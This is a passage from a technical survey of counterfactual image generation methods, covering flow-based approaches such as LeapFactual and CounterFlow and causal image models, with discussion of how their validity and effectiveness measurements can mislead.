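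Bias is easy to miscalculate when the targets lie in both directions, as in Ha and Bender's experiment. If every young face stopped at 75 instead of 80 and every old face at 15 instead of 10, the errors would be −5 and +5. With equal numbers of young and old faces, the average would be zero, although every edit fell five years short of its target. Counting the error as negative whenever the prediction falls short of the target, from either side, would give the correct bias of −5.

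## Flow models trained to carry an image to the target class

Singla and colleagues trained a generator to produce a face at a requested score, then ran it once per image. Two recent methods based on flow models also rely heavily on advance training. LeapFactual still queries the explained model after every move, while CounterFlow runs once and returns the result without checking it.

### How a flow moves an image

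A flow model gradually moves points from one distribution to another, for example from random noise to photographs. An image is a point whose coordinates are its pixel values, so moving the point changes the picture. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) divides the usual training method, flow matching, into four steps: choose a starting and a target distribution, choose a path between them, train a network to predict the velocity along the path, and move points at the predicted velocity.

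In the simplest version, each training example pairs a starting point x₀ with a target point x₁ and connects them with a straight line:

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point moves at a constant velocity of x₁ − x₀. The network receives only x_t and t and learns to predict this velocity by minimising the squared error. *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) explains that lines from different pairs can pass through the same point at the same time, and the network then learns the average of their velocities. If the lines from two equally common pairs cross with velocities of 3 and −1, it learns a velocity of 1.

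To move a new point, a solver takes many small steps:

x ← x + Δt · v(x, t)

where v is the network's velocity and Δt is the length of the step. A perfectly trained network would carry the starting points, as a group, onto the target distribution, though a single point need not reach the partner it had in training. The steps add no noise, so the same start always leads to the same end. The solver can also run backwards, which LeapFactual relies on.

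### LeapFactual: removing one class and adding another

LeapFactual, by Cao and colleagues, works in the latent space of an existing image generator. It trains a flow from random noise to the latent codes of real images, and the flow also takes as input the class that the explained model predicts for each image. To edit an image, LeapFactual runs the flow backwards with the current class as input, which ideally removes the information about that class and keeps everything else. It then runs the flow forwards with the target class. Cao and colleagues call the backward move a lift, the forward move a landing, and the two together a leap.

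Suppose each face's code is a single number, with the codes of "not smiling" faces centred on −2, those of "smiling" faces on 2, and random noise on 0. If the spread is the same everywhere, the flow can have a constant velocity of −2 for the first class and 2 for the second. A face that isn't smiling has the code −1.5, half a unit above the centre of its class. Lifting takes it to 0.5 and landing takes it to 2.5, half a unit above the centre of the "smiling" class. That half unit represents everything about the face except the smile, such as the hair and pose.

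A full leap usually changes the image more than necessary, so LeapFactual can shrink the velocities. At a tenth of the velocity, each leap moves this face by 0.4, from −1.5 to −1.1, −0.7, −0.3 and 0.1. If the classifier's boundary is at 0, the fourth leap flips the prediction. The current class and the target class are then the same, so further lifts and landings cancel out and the face stays at 0.1.

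After every leap, LeapFactual decodes the code into an image and classifies it with the explained model. The method doesn't need the model's gradient, so a plateau in the model's output can't stall it. It can still miss the target class because the number of leaps is limited.

Cao and colleagues tested LeapFactual on Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with tools for measuring their shape. They compared LeapFactual with a gradient search in the latent space and with a conditional generator, which encodes the digit, swaps the class label and decodes the result once.

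| Method | Reached the target class | Change in stroke thickness | Change in stroke length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent optimisation | 82.8% | 17% | 25% |
| Conditional generator | 94.2% | 9% | 30% |
| LeapFactual | 98.7% | 8% | 21% |
| LeapFactual, moved further | 99.1% | 9% | 27% |

They attribute the latent search's misses to vanishing gradients. The changes in shape are relative to the autoencoder's reconstruction of each digit, so they don't include any damage that encoding and decoding did to the original.

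For a harder test, they used 1,024 artificial faces from the image generator StyleGAN3. The explained model was CLIP, which matches pictures with text and here had to choose between "face" and "smiling face". The success rate was 70.6% with 5 leaps, 95.7% with 10, 98.2% with 15 and 99.3% with 20. As with FiRe's limit on updates, most of the images that missed the target early on reached it when given more leaps.

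Repeating the guided step seems to matter for flow-based generators in general. FiRe also uses a one-step generator from this family, and Zeng and colleagues found that a single guided step flipped only 41.6% of smile predictions. Fifteen steps at a fixed noise level flipped 95.2%, without the masks and stopping rule they added later.

### Why LeapFactual may go past the boundary

The face at 0.1 is just on the "smiling" side of the classifier's boundary. If people would see a smile only above 0.6, the classifier is wrong about this face. Cao and colleagues therefore added an optional second stage, called information injection, which makes the landing slightly longer than the lift. Each leap then adds more of the target class even after the prediction has flipped. With no lift and a landing at a tenth of the velocity, the face moves by 0.2 per leap and reaches 1.1 after five leaps, past both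 boundaries.

Cao and colleagues tried this on telescope images of galaxies from ten classes, such as spiral and cigar-shaped. They explained a weak classifier that was trained on 20% of the training images and had a test accuracy of about 81%. They used a stronger classifier as an oracle, which was trained on all the training images and had an accuracy of about 85%.

| Measure | Ordinary counterfactuals | After 25 injection leaps |
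|---|---|---|
| Explained model gives the target class | 98.2% | 96.1% |
| Stronger classifier gives the target class | 47.4% | 81.7% |
| LPIPS distance from the original | 0.065 | 0.132 |

The stronger classifier rejected more than half of the ordinary counterfactuals. After injection, its acceptance rate was nearly as high as its accuracy on real galaxies. Injection also doubled the distance from the original image and slightly lowered validity, although Cao and colleagues describe the explained model's rate as undiminished. Some images evidently crossed back over the explained model's decision boundary during the extra leaps.

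They then retrained the weak classifier with the edited galaxies added to its training data, each labelled with its target class. For every real image they had made one counterfactual for each of the nine other classes, so adding all of them meant nine edited galaxies for every real one. The accuracies are averages over five runs on real test images:

| Share of edited images added | Ordinary counterfactuals | Further-moved counterfactuals |
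|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| 10% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| 50% | 79.7% | 82.0% |
| 100% | 79.7% | 82.4% |

Ordinary counterfactuals lowered the accuracy because many of their labels were probably wrong. These images lie on the weak classifier's boundary, so training on them repeats its mistakes. Training on the images that were moved further closed about a third of the gap to the classifier trained on all the real images, which reached 85.3%. Both sets were the same size, so extra data alone can't explain the difference.

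This is stronger evidence than a high flip rate, because the final measurement uses real images and, as Bender, Kunz and colleagues argue, a model learns nothing useful from retraining on meaningless edits.

Cao and colleagues chose the injection settings by how often the stronger classifier accepted the images, and that classifier had been trained on all the data. A little information from the other 80% may therefore have reached the weak classifier. The effect is probably small because only a few settings were involved, but the gain was also small, at 1.3 percentage points.

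Injection also can't locate the true boundary between classes. The flow learned its classes from the explained model's predictions, so injection moves the image towards typical members of the class as that model defines it. This works when the predictions are mostly right, as they were for the galaxies. If a smile classifier relied on a copyright tag, many of the images it labelled "smiling" would have the tag, and injection could strengthen the tag as well as the smile.

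Whether to go past the boundary depends on what the image is for. The closest valid image shows where the explained model changes its decision, and further editing makes it show this less well. On smiles, Zeng and colleagues improved their FID from 3.47 to 1.98 by stopping as soon as the score reached 0.85, and the flip rate stayed at 99.9%. For new training data, an image well inside the class is safer. A developer could also look at both versions, since the faces at 0.1 and 1.1 together show that the classifier labels a face as smiling too early.

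### CounterFlow: one pass and no check

*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow that runs from images of one class to images of another without passing through noise. It works on pixels, so it needs no decoder. A single network takes the source and target classes as inputs and handles every pair of classes.

Training draws a batch of images that the explained model assigns to the source class and a batch that it assigns to the target class. It pairs each source image with the most similar target image in an autoencoder's latent space, so a green frog might be paired with a green truck instead of a red one. This pairing is the only part of the method that keeps the edit small.

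The loss has two terms:

‖v − (x₁ − x₀)‖² + λ · t · ℓ(f(x_t + δv), target)

The first term is the flow-matching loss. The second is the cross-entropy ℓ for the target class, computed by running the explained model f on the result of a short step of length δ = 0.05 along the predicted velocity. The factor t gives this term more weight towards the end of the path. λ is the weight of the classification loss, not of a distance penalty.

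To edit a new image, CounterFlow takes 40 steps and returns the result of the last one. It uses the model being explained only once, to find the source class, and does not check how that model scores the edited image. It still reached the target class for 100% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. C3LT, an older method that trains separate networks for every pair of classes, reached it for 99.0%.

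In most of the examples Sevellec and colleagues show, the prediction flips early on the path, and the remaining steps make the picture look more like the new class. CounterFlow therefore usually goes well past the boundary, as LeapFactual does with injection. It does so because its training paths end at real images of the target class, not at the boundary.

### What happens when a part is missing

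Sevellec and colleagues retrained CounterFlow with parts removed. They also report the edited images' FID against real images of the target class and against real images of the source class.

| Version | Reached the target class | FID to target class | FID to source class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 62.5 | 117.0 |
| No classification loss | 68.9% | 67.6 | 112.9 |
| Only the classification loss | 48.9% | 444.9 | 406.1 |
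| No source or target class as input | 8.6% | 121.7 | 83.2 |

Without the classification loss, nearly a third of the images missed the target class. If the flow matched the two distributions exactly, every image would cross the boundary, because the explained model assigns every target image used in training to the target class. Sevellec and colleagues say that matching the distributions doesn't guarantee this, but that is true only of an inexact match, so the misses show how far the learned flow is from an exact one. The classification loss helps by penalising velocity errors that leave an image on the wrong side of the boundary, which the flow-matching loss doesn't distinguish from other errors.

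More surprisingly, training on the classification loss alone did even worse. Its FIDs were above 400, meaning the pictures no longer resembled photographs. A likely reason is that this loss depends on only one short step from a blend of two real images. Nothing limits the velocity, so the network can learn one large enough to flip the prediction within that step. When the solver follows such velocities along the whole path, the image travels up to 20 times as far as it did in that step. It soon reaches regions where the network wasn't trained, and the velocities there may not lead to the target.

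In the third failure, the network doesn't receive the two classes as input. Without them, it can't distinguish a request for a ship from a request for a horse, so it learns an average over all the transitions. Sevellec and colleagues infer from the low source FID that the images barely left their source class.

A network without information about the target returns the same picture for each of the nine possible requests, so at most one of the nine can succeed. If the targets were spread evenly over the other classes, the highest possible success rate was 11.1%. A rate of 8.6% would then mean that about three quarters of the images left their source class, but usually not for the class the user requested. The classification loss may have contributed, because with random targets it is lowest for pictures that the classifier can't place in any class.

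The weight of the classification loss, λ, hardly affects validity once the loss is included. CounterFlow reached 100% validity with λ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, but its FID to the target class rose from 62.5 to 66.8 and then 74.0. Pairing mainly affects closeness to the source. With random partners, CounterFlow still reached 99.9% validity, but its FID to the source class rose from 117 to 125.

### A robust classifier is harder to satisfy

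Sevellec and colleagues also trained CounterFlow to explain a robust classifier, and the success rate fell to 83.5%. Low accuracy can't be the reason, because CounterFlow reached 100% on a deliberately impaired version of the ordinary classifier that was slightly less accurate than the robust one (86.3% of real images classified correctly, against 87.5%).

They suggest that small, barely visible changes are no longer enough to lower the classification loss. This agrees with the DVCE audit, where the robust network needed larger edits. The FID to the target class, 55.7, also supports this. It was the best in any of their CIFAR-10 experiments, even though the set included the 16.5% of images that missed the target class.

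If this explanation is right, some of CounterFlow's successes on the ordinary classifier may depend on the same barely visible changes.

### FastDiME's 16%

In the same comparison, FastDiME, which guides a diffusion model with the explained model's gradient, reached the target class for only 16% of the CIFAR-10 images. Its flip rate was much higher in other tests, at about 99% on faces and 99.8% to 100% when Zeng and colleagues used three versions of it to remove pacemakers from chest X-rays.

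The tasks differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Weng and colleagues developed FastDiME on faces of 128 × 128 pixels and medical images of 224 × 224. Their tasks had two classes, and the edit was often confined to a small feature, such as a smile or a pacemaker. CIFAR-10 images have a sixteenth as many pixels as those faces, and turning a frog into a ship requires replacing the whole object. FastDiME's mask may also hinder such an edit, because it keeps resetting areas that have hardly changed.

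The 16% also comes from a paper that proposes a competing method. Sevellec and colleagues fairly used FastDiME's official code and applied all methods to the same model. But they list detailed settings for CounterFlow and none for FastDiME, and settings can determine the result, as they did for DiME on high-resolution faces.

FastDiME's FID to the source class is another reason for caution. It was 175.6, the worst of the three methods, so the images had changed a great deal, even though 84% of them missed the target. If the guidance had only been too weak, those 84% should have looked much like the originals, and the FID should have been low. The diffusion model or the amount of noise may not have suited such small images. FastDiME failed in this setup, but that doesn't show that guided diffusion can't work on CIFAR-10.

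Another study also found low rates for FastDiME. When Bender, Kunz and colleagues used it to change blond hair in face images, only 8.4% of attempts flipped the predictions of both the explained model and a distilled copy. On tissue images, 34.6% did. These rates are lower partly because both models' predictions had to flip.

### Failed images make a method look better

Sevellec and colleagues warn against treating the FIDs of the failing versions as a measure of quality. An image that never leaves its source class stays close to that class, so misses lower the source FID. They also raise the target FID. In their tests, the version without class inputs had the best source FID, although it almost never did what the user asked.

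The same distortion affects measures of distance for single images. On Cao and colleagues' smiling faces, the average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.149 with 5 leaps and 0.180 with 20. A face stops changing once its prediction has flipped, so the increase must come from the 29.4% of faces that had not flipped after 5 leaps. Their distance grew by about 0.105 on average. The average is lower with 5 leaps only because the process stopped early on the faces that were harder to flip.

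Averaging edit distance over only the images that reach the target class can favor a method that fails on hard images, because the images that remain tend to be the easy ones. Suppose half of a set of faces need an edit of size 0.1 and the other half need 0.3. A method that flips the prediction on every face with these edits averages 0.2. A method that makes the same edits on the easy half and fails on the rest averages 0.1 over its valid images, although it did no better on any face. A fair comparison would average over only the images on which both methods succeeded and also report each method's flip rate.

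### When the judge also took part in training

CounterFlow is trained with a classification loss from the model being explained, and the same model is then used to check whether the edited images are valid, which is a correct test of validity. The test used images that the flow had not seen in training, so the 100% validity shows that what CounterFlow learned about changing this classifier's output generalizes to new images.

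A 100% flip rate on the test images doesn't show what the flow learned. Training rewards any pattern that raises the target score, whether it is a ship's hull or a faint texture that this particular network happens to respond to. A texture that works on the training images will probably work on the test images too.

CounterFlow has some protection against this, because the flow-matching loss pulls the edits towards real images of the target class. That loss alone took 68.9% of the images to the target, so most of the successes don't depend on the classification loss. The classification loss may add the other 31 percentage points by completing unfinished objects or by introducing adversarial patterns. FID worsens at higher values of λ, which is compatible with adversarial patterns but doesn't prove them, because stronger guidance can also spoil a picture in visible ways. Failed images can't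 have distorted the FID comparison, since validity was 100% throughout.

Testing the images on a second model would help show whether the classification loss adds visible features or just patterns that fool one network. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) counts an image as a success only if it also succeeds on a distilled copy of the classifier. Sevellec and colleagues could run a similar check without new training by testing the images made for the ordinary classifier on their robust one. If the robust classifier assigned many more images to the target class with the classification loss than without it, the loss must have added visible features.

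LeapFactual never uses the explained model's gradient, but its success rate has a related bias. It moves an image until the explained model predicts the target class, then stops. This favours images that the model wrongly assigns to the target class, because the method stops before they have changed enough. That is how the explained model could assign 98% of the ordinary galaxy counterfactuals to the target class while the stronger classifier assigned fewer than half of them to it.

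## Causal image models and the test of effectiveness

A doctor might ask what a patient's brain scan would look like if the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were larger. Researchers build causal image models to answer this kind of question. Their target is the value of an attribute, such as age or brain volume, rather than the prediction of a classifier being explained.

Here, a miss is an image that lacks the intended change, such as a face that should look 80 but still looks 25. If the face does look 80 but a smile classifier's output stays the same, the generator has worked, and the developer has learned that age makes little difference to the classifier for this face.

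### Three steps and three properties

A structural causal model treats each variable as a function of its direct causes and some unobserved noise. For an image x with known causes a, such as age and sex, this is

x = g(a, ε)

where ε covers everything else about the picture, such as the pose and the lighting. Generating a counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Abduction: infer ε from the original image and its attributes.
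2. Action: set the chosen attribute to the requested value and update any attributes that depend on it.
3. Prediction: run g with the new attributes and the old ε.

The second step needs a causal graph, which the researchers must supply. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial digits in which thicker strokes cause higher brightness. Making a digit thicker should therefore also brighten it, but brightening it should not change its thickness.

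Neural networks only approximate these steps. Monteiro and colleagues, in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, therefore turned three properties of every causal model into measurements:

- Composition: requesting the attributes that the image already has should change nothing.
- Reversibility: changing an attribute and then changing it back should restore the original, provided the change loses no information.
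- Effectiveness: the new image should have the requested attribute.

The first two are distances between images. Effectiveness needs a predictor P_k, usually a network trained on real images, to read attribute k from the generated image x*:

effectiveness_k = d_k(P_k(x*), a*_k)

Here a*_k is the requested value, and d_k is accuracy if that value is a class or absolute error if it is a number. The predictor has much the same role as an oracle for an explained classifier.

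A generator can do very well on some of these measures and still be useless. On coloured digits, returning every picture unchanged gives perfect composition and reversibility, but only 10.5% of the pictures show the requested digit. Monteiro and colleagues also tested a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a random code and decodes it. Without its encoder, the VAE produced the requested digit 97.1% of the time, but the result was unrelated to the original image, and the composition error was 19.0. The complete VAE produced the requested digit 98.7% of the time, with a composition error of 6.0.

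### Why the requested attribute may not appear

During training, the attributes given to the decoder always match the image. The code for a young face may already include information about its smooth skin, so the decoder can rebuild the face without using the age input. If a user later requests an age of 80, the code still describes a young face, and the decoder was never trained to resolve that conflict.

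Monteiro and colleagues could see this conflict in a hierarchical VAE (HVAE), which stores an image in many layers of codes, from coarse to fine. They kept some of the 42 layers from the original face, drew the rest at random and requested a change in smiling:

| Layers kept | Effectiveness (F1) | Composition error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.984 | 60.1 |
| 8 | 0.933 | 20.9 |
| 24 | 0.886 | 6.6 |
| 42 | 0.848 | 3.7 |

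The more of the original the model kept, the less often the requested expression appeared. Training involves a similar trade-off. A penalty with weight β limits how much information the codes carry, which makes the decoder rely more on the attributes. With all layers kept, raising β from 1 to 10 increased F1 from 0.536 to 0.952 but also increased the composition error from 1.8 to 12.2. If half of the requests were for a smile, regardless of the original expression, unchanged faces would score about 0.5. The requests therefore probably had no effect on most of the images from the model with β = 1.

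Diffusion models have the same problem for a different reason. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) explains that the noise added in training weakens the link between an image and its attributes, so the network can learn to ignore the attributes. In the paper's test on handwritten digits, an earlier diffusion method called DiffSCM produced the requested digit only 17.0% of the time. Leaving every digit unchanged would give about 10% if the requested digits were evenly spread. DiffSCM also had the lowest reversal error in the comparison, because it had changed the images so little.

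### Fine-tuning against a predictor

One remedy is to train the generator further with attribute classifiers. The generator produces counterfactuals, the classifiers q_k score them, and training minimises

−Σ log q_k(a*_k | x*)

while a second term holds the original training objective near the level it had already reached. Melistas and colleagues needed this step for the HVAE on celebrity faces, where it otherwise ignored the requested attributes.

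They compared VAEs, HVAEs and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by trying to fool a second network that separates real images from generated ones. Each row below gives the effectiveness for the attribute that the researchers changed:

| Attribute | Measure | VAE | HVAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: which digit | Accuracy | 0.775 | 0.972 | 0.451 |
| Digits: stroke thickness | Error | 0.109 | 0.086 | 0.228 |
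| Faces: glasses | F1 | 0.810 | 0.981 | 0.891 |
| Faces: young or old | F1 | 0.350 | 0.654 | 0.413 |
| Faces: gender | F1 | 0.909 | 0.949 | 0.982 |
| Faces: beard | F1 | 0.296 | 0.441 | 0.233 |
| Faces: baldness | F1 | 0.412 | 0.611 | 0.492 |
| Brain scans: brain volume | Error | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Brain scans: ventricular volume | Error | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Brain scans: slice number | F1 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

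The HVAE did best in eight of the ten rows. In one example where the request was for smaller ventricles, the HVAE shrank them, the VAE left them unchanged and the GAN enlarged them. The averages for ventricular volume match this example. The GAN was best at changing gender, but it also altered people's identity and the background.

The glasses result comes from a simple model with two unrelated attributes, while the other face results come from a model with four linked attributes. Some of those other results are poor even for the HVAE. The beard predictor reached an F1 of 0.972 on real faces, so it can't be the main reason for the low beard scores. Rare combinations, such as women with beards, may have contributed, as they did for C-VCE. The baldness predictor reached only 0.721 on real faces, which makes the HVAE's baldness score of 0.611 harder to interpret. F1 also depends on how common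 an attribute is among the requests, so comparisons between rows are unreliable.

Fine-tuning doesn't always help. On brain scans, the HVAE already responded to the requested attributes, and fine-tuning made it worse. On faces of 256 × 256 pixels, fine-tuning produced unrealistic artefacts. Melistas and colleagues, who report these results, suggest that the classifiers' gradients can no longer steer the pixels accurately at that size.

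### Stronger guidance changes other attributes too

Diffusion models can instead use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between two noise predictions, one made with the attributes (ε_c) and one without them (ε_∅):

ε̂ = ε_∅ + ω(ε_c − ε_∅)

With ω = 1 this is the ordinary prediction with attributes, and a larger ω pushes the image harder towards those attributes. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, point out that ε_c depends on every attribute. So if a user requests a smile on a young man's face, a high ω also pushes the image towards "young" and "male", an effect they call attribute amplification. In one mammogram, a request to change breast density also added circular skin markers.

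Their solution gives the attributes that should change and those that should stay fixed separate weights:

ε̂ = ε_∅ + ω_change(ε_change − ε_∅) + ω_fixed(ε_fixed − ε_∅)

Each new term is a noise prediction made using one group of attributes, with the other left blank. This requires three runs of the network per step instead of two, but no retraining. The formula assumes that the two groups are independent given the noisy image. The network was also never trained on partly blank attribute lists, although Xia and colleagues noticed no systematic artefacts from this.

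They measure effectiveness with AUROC, the chance that the predictor scores a random image with the attribute above a random one without it. The results for changing a smile were as follows, with AUROC in per cent:

| Images | Smiling | Male | Young | Reversal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 97.4 | 99.2 | 82.8 | |
| ω = 1 | 86.5 | 96.9 | 78.6 | 0.113 |
| ω = 2.5 for all attributes | 98.6 | 99.7 | 89.3 | 0.234 |
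| ω = 2.5 for smiling, 1.2 for the rest | 98.9 | 96.1 | 77.8 | 0.164 |
| ω = 2.5 for smiling, 1.5 for the rest | 98.3 | 98.2 | 82.6 | 0.177 |

Guiding all attributes equally made the smile much clearer, but it also doubled the reversal error and made the faces easier to sort by age than real photographs. With separate weights, the smile was just as clear and the reversal error rose about half as much.

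Xia and colleagues measure amplification relative to the images with ω = 1, which overstates it somewhat. Sex and age are harder to recognise in those images than in real photographs, so part of the later rise only restores what the generator had lost. Real photographs seem a better reference, though a rough one here because the edited faces are a balanced sample of 1,000. By that standard, the last row is the best of the four settings.

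Separate weights can also weaken an attribute that should stay fixed. When the requested change was to age and the weights were 3 and 1.2, the AUROC for "male" fell from 95.7% to 90.0%. This fall is an unrequested change, although the paper's comparison of methods marks lower values as better for attributes that should stay fixed.

Like guidance, fine-tuning amplifies attributes that were not meant to change. Xia and colleagues changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays with four methods, each of which raised the AUROC for sex by 7.3 to 7.6 points. The average AUROC for the other attributes rose by 9.0 points with a fine-tuned HVAE, 5.7 with a version designed to reduce amplification, 10.7 with ordinary guidance and 0.6 with guidance with separate weights.

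AUROC depends only on how the predictor ranks the images, so it isn't a success rate. If every face that should smile scored 0.3 and every other face 0.1, AUROC would be perfect even though no face passed a threshold of 0.5.

### Preserving the rest of the image

Rasal and colleagues try to limit the damage from guidance by improving the first step, abduction. An ordinary diffusion model stores the original image as a noise map, which it gradually changes while generating the new image. Their method, semantic abduction, adds a code for the overall content, as in a diffusion autoencoder, and keeps it fixed throughout.

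Without the extra code, raising ω from 1 to 3 increased the F1 for smiling from 95.7% to 99.6%, but more than tripled the reversal error, from 0.078 to 0.264. With the code, the guided versions had an F1 of only 94% to 96%, but they preserved faces much better. The LPIPS distance between the reconstructed face and its edited version was 0.07 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.16 for guided versions without the code.

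Weak guidance can be enough for a small, distinct feature. With the extra code and ω = 1.2, Rasal and colleagues removed 95% of the triangular skin markers and 92% of the circular ones from mammograms.

*Causal-Adapter* (2026) keeps a large text-to-image model frozen and trains a smaller network beside it to supply the attributes. A first version added the attribute values directly to the image's latent code, but editing one attribute also changed others. The final version gives each attribute its own word-like token in the prompt and builds the value into it, so brain volume can be any number rather than a phrase such as "large brain". An extra loss pulls tokens for the same attribute together and pushes tokens for different attributes apart. The loss should reduce amplification, but if it is too strong, it could also blur the difference between an age of 20 and one of 80, since both use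 the same token.

The largest reductions the paper reports in errors in the requested attribute, compared with earlier methods, are 91% on artificial pictures of a pendulum and 50% on brain scans. *Causal-Adapter* can also use classifier-free guidance with one weight for the whole prompt, which could bring amplification back.

### How far to trust the predictor

An effectiveness score can't be more reliable than the predictor used to measure it. For coloured digits, the predictor's average error on the colour of real images was 1.38 percentage points. Most generators trained on unbiased data scored between 1.3 and 1.6, so the differences among them are weak evidence of which is better.

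However, the predictor's error on real images is only a rough limit. The smile predictor had an F1 of 0.934 on real faces but 0.984 on the generated faces that kept one layer of the original. Those generated faces probably had more typical expressions, whereas real photographs include faint smiles and doubtful labels. A higher score than on real images can therefore mean that the generator exaggerates the attribute.

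A predictor may also rely on a correlated attribute. Monteiro and colleagues trained predictors on digits that each had their own range of colours, then used them to evaluate three VAEs trained on the same kind of data:

| Generator | Digit accuracy, unbiased predictor | Digit accuracy, biased predictor | Unwanted error in colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, β = 1 | 97.1% | 53.8% | 10.7 points |
| VAE, β = 2 | 98.9% | 48.3% | 10.4 points |
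| VAE with a different pixel model, β = 5 | 94.7% | 57.7% | 14.2 points |

The biased predictor reversed the ranking, giving the highest score to the VAE that changed the colour most when it should have changed only the digit. This is expected from a predictor that partly identifies digits by colour. The biased scores varied by up to ten points between training runs, so chance could explain the reversal but not the drop of about 40 points or more. Bias lowered the scores much less when 1% of the training digits had random colours. With the same kinds of VAE and predictors trained on such digits, the measured digit accuracy was 83% to 90%. Resampling the predictors' training data to break the link between digit and colour raised it to between 90% and 97%.

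Melistas and colleagues used different classifiers for fine-tuning and evaluation, because reusing the same ones would be circular. But both sets were trained on the same collection of faces, so they may share its biases.

An ordinary program can replace the predictor for some attributes, such as the slant of a handwritten digit, though nobody has a comparable program for the age of a face. Rasal and colleagues used such a program to measure slant. Without the extra code, raising ω from 1 to 4.5 cut the error in the requested slant by 73% but more than doubled the reversal error. The program has no learned weights that guidance could exploit, so guidance must really have changed the slant.
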